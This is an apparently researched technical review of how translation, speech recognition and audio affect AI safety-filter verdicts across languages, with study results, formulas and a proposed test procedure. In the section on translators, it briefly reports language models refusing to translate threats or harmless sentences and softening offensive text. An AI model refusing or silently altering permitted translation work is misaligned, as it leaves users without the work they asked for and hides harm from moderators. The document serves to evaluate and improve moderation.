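The question "How do I get into a locked car?" could come from a thief or from an owner who has lost the key. If Gemma is almost evenly split between the two labels, a slightly more formal verb in Turkish may change its verdict, even though a bilingual reader would call the translation perfect. Translation is much less likely to change the verdict on a request for bomb-making instructions. The results for three of the test sets fit this explanation.

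| Test set | Same label as in English | Intent preserved, according to Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (plainly harmful requests) | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| XSTest (harmless requests that look harmful, and harmful counterparts) | 90.2% | 99.7% |
| JBB-Behaviors (harmful requests and similar harmless ones) | 89.7% | 99.9% |

JBB-Behaviors had the lowest label agreement despite having the highest score for meaning (99.6%), so bad translation is unlikely to explain most of its label changes. That score is probably too high, though, because language models tend to judge translations leniently. Al Sahili and colleagues use it only to find suspicious items. They have designed a check by bilingual people but have not finished it.

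*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that even leading safety filters frequently change their verdict when a text is paraphrased without changing its meaning. To measure the effect of translation, researchers therefore also need to know how often rewording within one language changes the verdict.

In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 filters that check each action an AI agent is about to take, such as a bank transfer. They translated only the user's request and left the action and its correct label unchanged. To measure the background rate of changed verdicts, they also made one version of the request that differed only in spacing and six that reworded it in English. One filter, ShieldAgent, changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili and 1.6% when only the spacing changed. For every general-purpose model, rewording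 in English changed at most 1.4 percentage points more verdicts than the spacing change did. Among the filters that reacted to translation, changing the language had a larger effect than changing the wording.

Translation barely changed the strongest models' verdicts in that test, but verdicts can be stable because they don't depend on the request. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts when the researchers withheld the user's request, so it was evidently basing them on other information.

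Careful human translation does not make verdicts stable either. In *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), native speakers translated 500 prompts into 12 South Asian languages. Ten models answered the prompts, and GPT-4o sorted the answers into safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous. All 12 versions of a prompt led to the same category only 12.8% of the time. This figure makes verdicts seem less stable than they are, because one differing answer out of 12 counts as disagreement. If each version had an independent 84% chance of producing the prompt's usual category, all 12 would do so about 12% of the time (0.84¹²).

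### Translating answers into English

A cascade with an English filter translates into English, the opposite direction from these prompt tests. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) provides some evidence on that direction. The researchers gave ten models harmful requests along with web pages containing the requested help. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. They then translated a sample of the answers into English with Meta's NLLB model and had GPT-4o score them again.

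| Answers in | Language of the request | Answers tested | Same label | Harmless → harmful | Harmful → harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | Igbo | 163 | 72.4% | 31 | 14 |
| Igbo | English | 169 | 85.8% | 20 | 4 |
| Swahili | Swahili | 148 | 83.1% | 18 | 7 |
| Swahili | English | 171 | 90.1% | 8 | 9 |
| Lao | Lao | 75 | 82.7% | 10 | 3 |
| Haitian Creole | Haitian Creole | 76 | 94.7% | 3 | 1 |

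In the first row, 36% of the answers that GPT-4o had labelled harmless were labelled harmful in English, and 18% of the harmful ones were labelled harmless. The shift towards "harmful" was statistically significant in the first three rows. In the fourth, 17 labels changed, but comparing only the totals would miss nearly all of these changes because the number of harmful answers only fell from 85 to 84.

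Many of the changes involved borderline scores. When Nawal and colleagues counted only scores of 4 or 5 as harmful, agreement for Igbo and Swahili rose to between 89.9% and 94.6%. The choice of translator also affected the labels. When they retranslated 73 of the answers to Igbo requests with Microsoft's software, the two English versions received different labels in 27% of cases. GPT-4o judged English text both times, so a poor grasp of Igbo cannot explain those differences.

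It is less clear why more answers looked harmful in English translation. GPT-4o may have overlooked harm in the originals, or NLLB's translations may have added some. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled even fewer of the original answers harmful than GPT-4o had, which counts against the first explanation. Labels from native speakers could settle the question, but the study had them only for English, Chinese and Hindi. The sample was chosen to be about half harmful, so its rates do not apply to ordinary traffic.

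### When a safe answer is a failure to understand

An answer can be harmless because the model refused or because it did not understand the question. Nawal and colleagues asked four small models (3 to 14 billion parameters) to state in English the goal of each harmful request. The models succeeded for 99.2% of the English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

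The researchers then had another language model sort the answers that GPT-4o had labelled harmless. When the small models had to answer in Igbo or Swahili, only 17.9% of these answers were refusals. In 79.2%, the model either gave the language as its reason for not answering or produced something unusable. For four commercial models, refusals made up between 77% and 91% of the answers labelled harmless in each language. No human checked this sorting, but *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in ten African languages, where models often failed to help with unsafe requests because their command of the language was poor, without refusing.

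When a cascade is tested for safety, a translation error can look like a success. If translation turns a request for a weapon into nonsense and the assistant replies, "I'm not sure what you mean," a scorer who checks only for harmful replies will record a pass. The same translation system could also garble a caller's request for an ambulance, so the test should include harmless requests and count refusals and misunderstandings separately.

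Model judges seem to recognise refusals slightly better than harmful help. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared two model judges with human labels on 185 answers. The judges matched the human labels on refusal in 182 and 183 cases, and on harmful help in 178 and 177.

### Why severe mistranslations barely change the average

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate bad translation from other reasons why models behave less safely in some languages. They tested 61 configurations of 16 commercial models on 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, with ten answers to each, and collected 1.9 million answers. They then fitted a model from educational testing, where statisticians use it to separate a pupil's ability from a question's difficulty:

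P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here σ converts any number into a probability. θ is the AI model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. β is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. τ is the extra difficulty of a particular prompt in a particular language, so a mistranslation should show up there.

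Across all prompts, the correlation between τ and automatic scores of translation quality was about −0.10, so translation quality explained about 1% of the variation in the prompt-specific gap (the square of the correlation). Automatic scores are imperfect, but native speakers' ratings of 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali had an even weaker correlation with τ (−0.01).

But the native speakers rated 40 of the 945 translations as poor or unintelligible. Six of those 40 were among the 50 prompts with the most extreme τ, where about two would be expected by chance. In Bengali, "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car", and a question about selling drugs to children became one about selling medicine. In Chinese, a question about drugging somebody's drink became one about secretly drinking it. These are clear cases of harm loss, and a filter that passed the translated text would be classifying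 that text correctly.

Just as rare errors barely lower an average quality score, they explain very little of the overall variation in verdicts, however disastrous they are. Suppose that a translator ruins a share q of harmful prompts, and that this lowers the filter's detection rate for those prompts by d. The share of the variation in verdicts that the ruined prompts explain is:

q(1 − q)d² / V

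V, the total variance of the verdicts, equals the overall detection rate multiplied by the overall miss rate. If ten of 10,000 harmful prompts (q = 0.001) are so badly translated that the filter misses them all, and it detects 90% of the rest (d = 0.9), then V is about 0.091. Mistranslation then explains 0.9% of the variation in verdicts, even though it accounts for all ten of those misses.

Nawal and colleagues found that their ten models were more likely to fetch a web page for a harmful request in Igbo than in English, by 27.5 percentage points. The gap was still 23.3 points on the 202 of 296 Igbo translations that three model judges accepted. Faulty translation may therefore explain some of the gap, but not most of it.

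Accurate translations can also produce large gaps. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers examine 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme values of τ, and 12 of the prompts had a cultural or conceptual mismatch. One was a request for somebody's US Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. The hot-wiring prompt also had a very large gap in Thai, although its Thai version was not one of the six severe mistranslations.

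### A test procedure for a pipeline

To measure how often a cascade changes safety verdicts, a developer has to compare several versions of the same utterance. The following procedure combines the best features of these studies.

1. **Record matched speech.** Native speakers record harmful and harmless requests on the same subjects, so that the filter cannot succeed by recognising the topic. Azime and colleagues did this in writing, with two safe and two unsafe prompts for each scenario. The recordings should include negations, drug names, slang and the accents of the product's users.
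2. **Label the source.** Three native speakers listen to each recording and independently label it as harmful or harmless, and by type of harm. Labels from an existing test set need checking too. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the 315 supposedly harmful prompts by their wording alone, it rated 45 as harmless or mostly so.
3. **Replace one stage at a time.** People produce a reference transcript and a reference translation, which the developer combines with the machine versions as in the table below. A person who translates a faulty machine transcript must translate what it says and leave its errors in place.
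4. **Label the English texts.** Readers who don't know the source label each English text. Their labels show whether the text itself has changed, separately from the filter's verdict.
5. **Run the filter with controls.** It labels every text several times, along with versions that differ only in spacing and human paraphrases in English. The developer also reverses the meaning of some sentences, because a filter that never changes its verdict may be ignoring the words.

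| Transcript | Translation | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | The filter's own errors |
| Machine | Human | The effect of speech recognition |
| Human | Machine | The effect of translation |
| Machine | Machine | The effect of the whole cascade |

Suppose the filter flags a threat in the first row but misses it in the third. If the English readers also find the machine translation harmless, the translator has removed the threat and needs fixing. If they still recognise a threat, the filter has failed on awkward English. The filter's verdicts alone would not distinguish these two faults. The readers' labels also provide the loss and gain rates for the formulas in the last section.

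Recordings that drop out of the test need counting, because they are rarely a random sample. Zhou and colleagues used a model to check whether their partly translated prompts had kept their intent, and excluded any prompt that did not pass in every version. This removed 14 of 17 requests about chemical and biological harm, mostly because the model returned no verdict. The model also rejected 24 copyright prompts that were still in their original English. Running some unchanged texts through a checker would reveal this kind of fault.

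Studies should report results separately for each language and type of harm, and include verdict changes in both directions. In the study by Al Sahili and colleagues, agreement varied by only three points between languages but by almost ten between test sets. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that a few requests caused most of the changes. After one translation into Turkish, a filter blocked 92% of the associated actions instead of 12%. Studies should also break down the judge's reliability by language and type of harm, although *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of model judges, describes studies that pool it across languages.

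### How many recordings a test needs

A test that finds no changed verdicts does not prove that the rate is zero. If each recording has a probability p of a changed verdict, the chance of seeing no changes in n independent recordings is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

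For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

| Recordings with no changed verdict | Rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

Al Sahili and colleagues plan a human check of 15 items per language, ten of them about safety. Even if none of the ten has an error, the true error rate for safety prompts in that language could still be as high as about 26% (the 3/n rule gives 30%, which is slightly too high for such a small sample). *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports about 97% agreement in a human review of 100 randomly chosen prompts. Three faulty translations in 100 are compatible with a true rate between 0.6% and 8.5%.

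Only independent recordings count towards the sample size. Running one sentence through the filter ten times measures how noisy the filter is, but adds only one sentence to the sample. The 1,220 agent actions in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's test came from only 58 different user requests, so a single bad translation could affect many actions.

To rule out a loss rate above 1%, a developer would need 300 harmful recordings with no losses. Doing this for each combination of ten languages and five types of harm would take 15,000 recordings. A smaller team could combine the types of harm within each language and publish the weaker limit that results. It could also add deliberately difficult recordings, such as fast speech with a faint "not". These reveal faults quickly, but the team would need to count them separately because their failure rate does not apply to everyday speech.

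## Should text be moderated in translation or in the original language?

A cascade that translates speech into English produces both a transcript in the original language and a translation, and a filter could check either. In the broadest comparison so far, checking the translation worked better for most languages, unless the developer had a filter trained on similar text in the original language. Newer multilingual filters may have changed this, but the main tests of them did not include a pipeline that translates first.

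### How the two designs work

Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *X-Guard*, describe a translate-then-classify system with three steps:

1. A program identifies the language. English text skips to step 3.
2. A translation model turns any other text into English. The researchers gave this model extra training on harmful text in 132 languages, because they suspected that ordinary translation models had seen too little of it.
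3. An English classifier writes a short assessment and then labels the text safe or unsafe.

If text is translated into English before moderation, the classifier only has to learn to recognise harmful text in English, where labelled examples are plentiful, but translation errors can make it mislabel text. X-Guard labelled 97.2% of English test texts correctly but averaged 70.4% across 132 languages, and the researchers traced the low scores in several languages to specific translation failures.

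A multilingual filter works on the original text, so it needs no translator when it runs, but it has to learn to recognise harmful text in each language. Labelled examples are scarce outside English, so developers often translate English ones. *CREST* (2025) describes a filter meant to cover 100 languages. Its developers sorted the languages into groups and trained the filter on translations into only 13 of them, one or two from each group.

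Translation errors can therefore affect both designs, but at different times. When a pipeline is running, one bad translation can cause a message to be misjudged. In training, a bad translation is one wrong example among thousands, and developers can look for such examples before training. *CultureGuard* (2025) translates each example back into English and compares its safety label with the original one. *MrGuard* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o-mini to relabel each translation and discards any whose label has changed.

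Translated training examples still leave gaps. A dataset translated from English will not include an insult that exists only in Tagalog. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes training translations in which Hindi is always in Devanagari script, although many people type Hindi in Latin letters.

### The comparison in 17 languages

*Translate, then Detect* compares 27 pipelines built from five translation systems and nine classifiers. Researchers at Meta and two universities tested them on real posts and comments in 17 languages that human annotators had labeled.

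Their main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC). A classifier gives each text a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which to flag it. The ROC curve plots the detection rate (TPR) against the false-alarm rate (FPR) at every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area beneath it:

AUC = ∫ TPR d(FPR)

A classifier's AUC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen toxic text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three toxic texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless texts score 0.5 and 0.1. The toxic text scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

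The researchers compared the best translated pipeline in each language with two kinds of classifier that worked on the original text. One kind was trained on data that matched the test data, for example French social media posts for both. The other was trained on different data, such as posts when the test used video comments. The table shows the AUC for ten of the languages.

| Language | Original text, matching training data | Original text, other training data | Translated into English |
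|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.88 | – | 0.99 |
| Turkish | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| German | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| French | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Russian | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Ukrainian | – | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Portuguese | – | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Thai | – | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Arabic | – | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Telugu | – | 0.43 | 0.49 |

Moderating text in translation worked better in 13 of 16 languages than using original-language classifiers trained on other data. When the classifiers were trained on matching data, translation worked better in only 3 of 7 languages (Amharic, German and Turkish). The two approaches scored the same to two decimal places in French and Italian, and translation did much worse only in Russian.

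Four of translation's 13 wins are doubtful. They came from a group of six languages (Hebrew, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu) in which both designs scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Five of the six languages shared one dataset, so something may be wrong with its labels. If the labels were reversed, translation would have lost in those four languages. Without the six languages, translation won in nine of the remaining ten.

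The comparison also favored translation because the researchers could pick the best pipeline from many combinations of translator and English classifier, while some languages had only one classifier for the original text. When the researchers used the same classifier for both designs, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

The AUC does not account for the difficulty of choosing a threshold. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested a multilingual toxicity classifier that typically scored harmless test sentences at 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With one threshold for all languages, such a classifier will miss abuse in one language and flag innocent remarks in another. Translating all text into English and using a single English classifier might reduce this problem, but an AUC cannot show whether it does.

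### Languages with few resources

The Meta researchers compared one English classifier, used after translation, with one multilingual classifier. The advantage of translating grew with the amount of web text available in the language and with the estimated quality of the translations. Translation models also learn from text, so they tend to be poor for languages with little of it, and the English classifier then receives badly translated sentences. The researchers warn that translation could widen the gap between well-served and badly served languages. Amharic was an exception, with the least web text of the 17 languages but the highest score after translation.

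Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model, was also tested as a judge. In six of the seven languages with the fewest resources, it judged toxicity more accurately from English translations than from the original text. This suggests that as a language's resources decrease, the model's ability to judge toxicity declines faster than its ability to translate.

An ordinary English classifier did even better than the judge on translated text in six of the seven languages. Both received English, so a poor grasp of the original language cannot fully explain the judge's weaker results. The classifier had learned what annotators count as toxic from a large set of labelled comments, while the judge had only a written instruction.

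Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and newer models may perform more evenly across languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) reports a test in which 13 models from 2025 and 2026 gave unsafe answers to 24.5% of harmful prompts in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones. However, the test measured how safely models answer, and a model that refuses harmful prompts well may still be poor at moderating text.

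### When the translator refuses

A safety-trained language model may decline to translate a threat and write "I can't help with that" instead. The filter then receives this harmless sentence and passes it.

To reduce refusals, the Meta researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B extra training on translation examples. Refusals fell in every language. Human annotators checked a sample of messages that the original model had apparently refused and found that the retrained model had translated all of them. The AUC rose in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with more resources, but detection got worse in some languages with few resources.

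Stronger models seem to rarely refuse to translate hateful text. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) had five language models each translate about 4,550 Urdu posts, many of them hateful. GPT-4o refused 23 (0.5%), and the other four models refused six in total. The researchers had told the models to preserve the tone and not to soften anything, which may have reduced refusals.

A developer could flag every message that the translator refuses to translate. This would cause some false alarms, because translators also refuse harmless text. *MultiSlav* (2025) gives the example of "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded". A language model translated this into Polish, but its safety filter blocked the translation into Czech.

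Another option is to send messages that the language model refuses to translate to a conventional translation service, which will typically translate harmful text. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for training data, in which a safety filter identifies unsafe English examples and sends them to Google's translation service. A live pipeline would instead have to detect refusals, and it could mistake other output for them. In the Meta study, only 40% of the apparent refusals that annotators checked in Levantine Arabic were real.

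Softened translations are harder to detect than refusals. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* states that safety training often leads language models to clean up offensive expressions. The output is an ordinary sentence without the insult, so a refusal detector would not flag it.

### What newer multilingual filters can do

Tests of multilingual filters usually report F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with the detection rate:

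F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

The scores below are percentages from *OpenGuardrails* (2025). The test was RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts adapted to each language by hand and labelled by native speakers.

| Filter | English | Spanish | Arabic | Indonesian | Average of less common languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 80.3 | 17.3 | 41.5 | 37.5 |
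| ShieldGemma 9B | 75.8 | 70.6 | 50.9 | 61.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 48.3 | 46.6 | 50.7 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B (strict) | 92.1 | 88.9 | 88.4 | 75.3 | 83.9 |

WildGuard was trained only on English examples. It is excellent in English but nearly useless in Arabic, so developers who want to use it for Arabic text have to translate the text into English first. Qwen3Guard covers 119 languages, and its performance drops much less from English to Arabic. Its strict mode counts controversial texts as unsafe, while its loose mode counts them as safe (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025).

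A filter may not need much training data in languages other than English. Yang and colleagues trained theirs on 30,000 English examples and only 6,000 in other languages. On RTP-LX it scored 91.0 on average in its five training languages and 86.9 in three languages it was not trained on (French, Hindi and Swahili).

The gaps are larger on harder tests. Sabadin and colleagues used sentences that native-speaking experts had written or checked. Some expressed hatred without slurs or swearing. Others were harmless but resembled hate speech, for example by quoting an insult to condemn it. The table shows the error rates of two multilingual filters.

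| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

PolyGuard missed few hateful sentences in most languages, but only because it flagged more than half of the harmless ones. In Arabic and romanised Hindi, neither filter separated hateful from harmless sentences much better than chance, with AUCs of 0.59 and 0.54. The 8B version of Qwen3Guard had a higher average AUC than the smallest version in the other nine languages (0.81 against 0.65), but hardly any higher in Arabic and romanised Hindi.

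These sentences are deliberately difficult, and both filters were designed to check requests to chatbots, so error rates in ordinary use should be lower. For a voice product, the Arabic result is more worrying than the romanised Hindi one, since a recogniser set to Hindi normally outputs Devanagari.

African languages show similar gaps. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well filters detect whether a chatbot has broken a written policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B had an F1 of 97.3 when the policy and the conversation were in English. Its average F1 fell to 84.9 when the conversation was in one of ten African languages, and to 78.3 when the policy was translated as well. A developer who uses this filter should therefore leave the policy in English. Translating the conversation into English could recover up to 12 points if translation errors lowered F1 by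 less than the language gap does now, but the study did not test this.

### Direct comparisons with a multilingual filter

Upadhayay and Behzadan compared X-Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, which received the original text. The table shows what share of about 500 texts per language each system labelled correctly.

| Language | X-Guard (translates first) | Llama Guard 3 8B (original text) |
|---|---|---|
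| English (no translation) | 97.2% | 92.4% |
| Hindi | 85.0% | 72.8% |
| German | 82.8% | 79.0% |
| Portuguese | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| Thai | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| Italian | 73.1% | 80.4% |
| Spanish | 70.8% | 80.6% |
| French | 70.4% | 87.2% |

Moderating the translation worked better than moderating the original text in four of the seven languages, though the differences in German and Portuguese are small enough to be due to chance. Translation had its worst results in Spanish and French. Good translators exist for both languages, so the problem is probably X-Guard's own translation model.

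The test favoured X-Guard in two ways. Its classifier was trained on labels from the same panel of AI judges that labelled the test, and it was already ahead in English. The test texts were also machine translations from English, which are probably easier to translate back than real speech. Llama Guard 3 is also much weaker than the best multilingual filters of 2026.

Kara-Isitt and colleagues had each of their five models label the Urdu posts as hateful, offensive or normal, once in the original and once in the model's own English translation. Between 15.9% and 31.6% of the labels differed. The models flagged 2.4% to 9.9% of posts only in translation, which the researchers describe as harm missed in Urdu. They did not check which label was right, so some of those flags could be false alarms. Most of the differences were other changes, such as from offensive to normal or from hateful to offensive.

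The choice of translator also affected the labels. When three of the models relabelled 125 of the posts, 12.0% to 15.2% of labels changed with Google's translations and 19.2% to 24.8% changed with those from Meta's NLLB.

### Choosing a design, or using both

Translating text before moderating it is the better starting point when the translator handles the language well and the developer has no labelled text in that language. In the Meta study, both conditions held for Ukrainian, Portuguese and Thai, and translation raised AUC by 0.10 to 0.21 for these languages.

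Filtering the original text is better when the developer has labelled examples of the kind of speech the product receives. It also has an advantage when the harm depends on wording that a translator is likely to lose, as in dialects and mixed languages. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) adds languages with complex word forms to these examples.

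A developer can test both designs on the same labelled texts, but small tests can show large gaps between languages by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a filter has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, tests with 100 texts per language will show an average gap of 9.2 points between the best and worst languages. They recommend about 200 texts per language to detect a 10-point shortfall and about 800 to detect a 5-point one.

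Because a cascade already produces both texts, checking both costs only one more classifier. Suppose the filter for the original detects 85% of harmful requests, the filter for the translation detects 80%, and each has a false-alarm rate of 2%. If their errors are independent and one request in 1,000 is harmful, combining them gives these results:

| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flags that are right |
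|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 85% | 2% | 4% |
| Flag if either filter objects | 97% | 4% | 2% |
| Flag if both filters object | 68% | 0.04% | 63% |

The first combined rule suits a product that sends flagged requests for closer review, and the second suits one that blocks them automatically. Real gains will be smaller because the filters' errors are not independent. A veiled threat is hard for both filters to detect, and a word the recogniser gets wrong affects both the transcript and its translation.

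A pipeline could save time by checking the original first and checking the translation only when the first verdict is unclear. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) similarly uses a small filter that takes about 0.02 seconds per request and passes uncertain cases to a larger one. But this approach relies on the first filter having low confidence when it is wrong. In a language where that filter performs near chance, the developer should check the translation every time.

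## Does moderation work better on audio or on transcripts?

When the transcript is accurate, text classifiers usually detect harmful wording at least as well as audio models, which have had far less labelled data to learn from. Audio helps more when the recogniser makes many errors, or when the harm lies in tone of voice, the speaker's identity or a sound such as a gunshot. The largest comparison on real recordings favoured audio, although extra training accounts for part of the gain.

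### Three designs

In the first design, which cascades use, a text classifier labels the transcript. These classifiers benefit from years of work on moderating comments and messages.

An audio classifier works directly on the sound, without a transcript. An encoder turns a few seconds of audio into a list of numbers, and a small network converts those into a score for each type of abuse. The classifier doesn't have to decide whether an unclear word was "kill" or "bill" before it scores the clip. But it has to be trained on labelled recordings, which are scarce.

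The third design is a judge that receives both the recording and the transcript. It is usually an audio-language model (a language model that also accepts sound), and it outputs a verdict or a score. In principle, it can use the audio to correct the transcript, but the models in Billa's tests often followed the text when the two disagreed.

### Early comparisons

*DeToxy* (Ghosh, Lepcha and colleagues, 2021) compared transcript and audio classifiers on about 20,000 English clips, a quarter of them toxic. The text classifier had an F1 of 0.934 on human transcripts but only 0.72 to 0.74 on machine transcripts, below the audio classifier's 0.877. The speech recognisers had word error rates of 27% to 43%, so the audio classifier did better mainly because the machine transcripts were so poor.

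By 2024, that advantage had gone. For *MuTox*, Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) collected labelled clips in 30 languages and trained a small classifier that could work from either the recording or Whisper's transcript. Averaged over the languages, its AUC was 0.79 on recordings and 0.80 on transcripts. The gap was much wider in some languages. The classifier did far better on transcripts in English (0.75 against 0.63) and on recordings in Dutch (0.87 against 0.76). With thresholds set for equal precision, it detected 58% of toxic clips from transcripts and 48% from recordings.

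The researchers chose clips in a way that favoured transcripts. They used text classifiers to pick out likely toxic clips from their wording, so a hostile remark in polite words had little chance of being included. They acknowledge this possible bias.

*AHELM* (2025) later tested general audio-language models on the same dataset, and GPT-4o mini Audio was the most accurate at 87.4%. Averaged over languages, about 11% of MuTox's test clips are toxic, so if *AHELM* kept those proportions, labelling every clip harmless would have scored higher, at about 89%.

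Audio may help a classifier distinguish an attack on a group from a mention of it. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) relabelled 1,954 of the English and Spanish clips and noted which mentioned a gender, religion or other group. One harmless clip, for example, condemned a man for killing Jews. With only the transcript, the MuTox classifier had a higher false-alarm rate on clips that mentioned a group than on other clips, but with the recording as well, it had a lower one.

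However, the version with audio had the lowest F1 of the four classifiers in the study, and a classifier that misses a lot tends to raise few false alarms. Detoxify, which uses only text, also had a low false-alarm rate that fell when a clip mentioned a group. Transcription errors did not cause the bias. Annotators found mistakes in 21% of the transcripts, but correcting them barely changed the false-alarm rate for clips that mentioned groups.

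### 24,000 conversations with one unsafe turn

These early studies used isolated clips. Ivry and Watanabe (2026) tested whole conversations in *LALM-as-a-Judge* and found that even a nearly perfect transcript can make a judge perform considerably worse.

The researchers started with 100 harmless English conversations of 3 to 10 turns. GPT-4o rewrote one turn at a time to make it unsafe, in eight categories such as hate, deception and self-harm, and at five levels of severity, from a barely noticeable hint to explicit violence. A speech synthesiser then read the new turn in the original speaker's voice. This produced 24,000 conversations, each differing from a harmless one in a single turn. Five people checked a sample and flagged, on average, 97% of the unsafe conversations and 15% of the safe ones.

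Each judge gave every conversation a score from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). Let s₀ be the average score of the harmless conversations and sᵢ the average at severity level i. The drop at that level, and the judge's sensitivity, are:

Δᵢ = s₀ − sᵢ

Sensitivity = the smallest of Δ₁, Δ₂, Δ₃, Δ₄ and Δ₅

Suppose a judge gives harmless conversations an average score of 0.85, severe ones 0.10 and very mild ones 0.60. The score drops by 0.75 for severe conversations and by 0.25 for very mild ones. If the drops for the other three levels fall in between, the sensitivity is 0.25, which is the drop for the level that the judge separates least well from harmless talk. Sensitivity is not a detection rate, because the judge never has to label a conversation "safe" or "unsafe".

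The text-only judge was Llama-3.1-8B. Its results show how much changed when Whisper's transcripts replaced the correct text. The last column gives the share of severity-level pairs that the judge ordered correctly.

| Transcript | Word error rate on unsafe turns | Sensitivity | Severity levels in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct text | 0% | 0.457 | 94% |
| Whisper-Large | 1.95% | 0.282 | 92% |
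| Whisper-Base | 5.27% | 0.288 | 92% |

Sensitivity fell by 38% with fewer than 2% of words wrong. Ivry and Watanabe argue that this is because only a few words in an unsafe turn show that it is unsafe. If the recogniser gets one of them wrong, the threat may disappear from the text, while the judge still correctly ranks the threats that remain. Some topics were also harder to transcribe. Whisper-Large's word error rate was 2.83% for self-harm, compared with 1.53% for hate.

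Lost words are probably not the whole explanation, though. If unsafe turns average 20 words and errors are independent, a word error rate of 1.95% leaves about two-thirds of the turns without any error:

(1 − 0.0195)²⁰ ≈ 0.67

Even if every error destroyed all the evidence in the turn where it occurred, sensitivity would fall by only about 33%. Whisper-Base made 2.7 times as many errors as Whisper-Large, yet the judge did no worse with Whisper-Base's transcripts. Other differences from the correct text may matter, such as punctuation or where one turn ends and the next begins. Prompt choice does not explain the fall, because the researchers selected the best prompt for each kind of transcript.

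### Judges that audio did not help

Adding audio to the correct text barely improved sensitivity, although a recording should restore evidence that a transcript has lost. Qwen2-Audio rose from 0.229 to 0.231, and Audio Flamingo 3 stayed at 0.28. From audio alone, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 0.154, and the highest score was MERaLiON's 0.229. None of these scores was higher than the 0.282 that the text-only judge achieved with Whisper-Large's faulty transcripts.

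A further comparison covered six judges that accept audio.

| Judge | Correct text only | Audio only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERaLiON-2-10B | 0.204 | 0.169 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.066 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.037 | −0.064 | 0.048 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.028 | 0.089 | 0.090 |
| Qwen2-Audio | −0.015 | 0.011 | −0.114 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | −0.126 | −0.158 | −0.109 |

A negative score means that, for at least one severity level, the judge rated the unsafe conversations safer than the harmless ones. Qwen2.5-Omni gained most from audio, but its confidence intervals overlap. Some of these scores differ greatly from those in the main test (Qwen2-Audio scored 0.229 there with correct text), and the paper does not explain why. Comparisons within a row are therefore more reliable than comparisons between the two tests.

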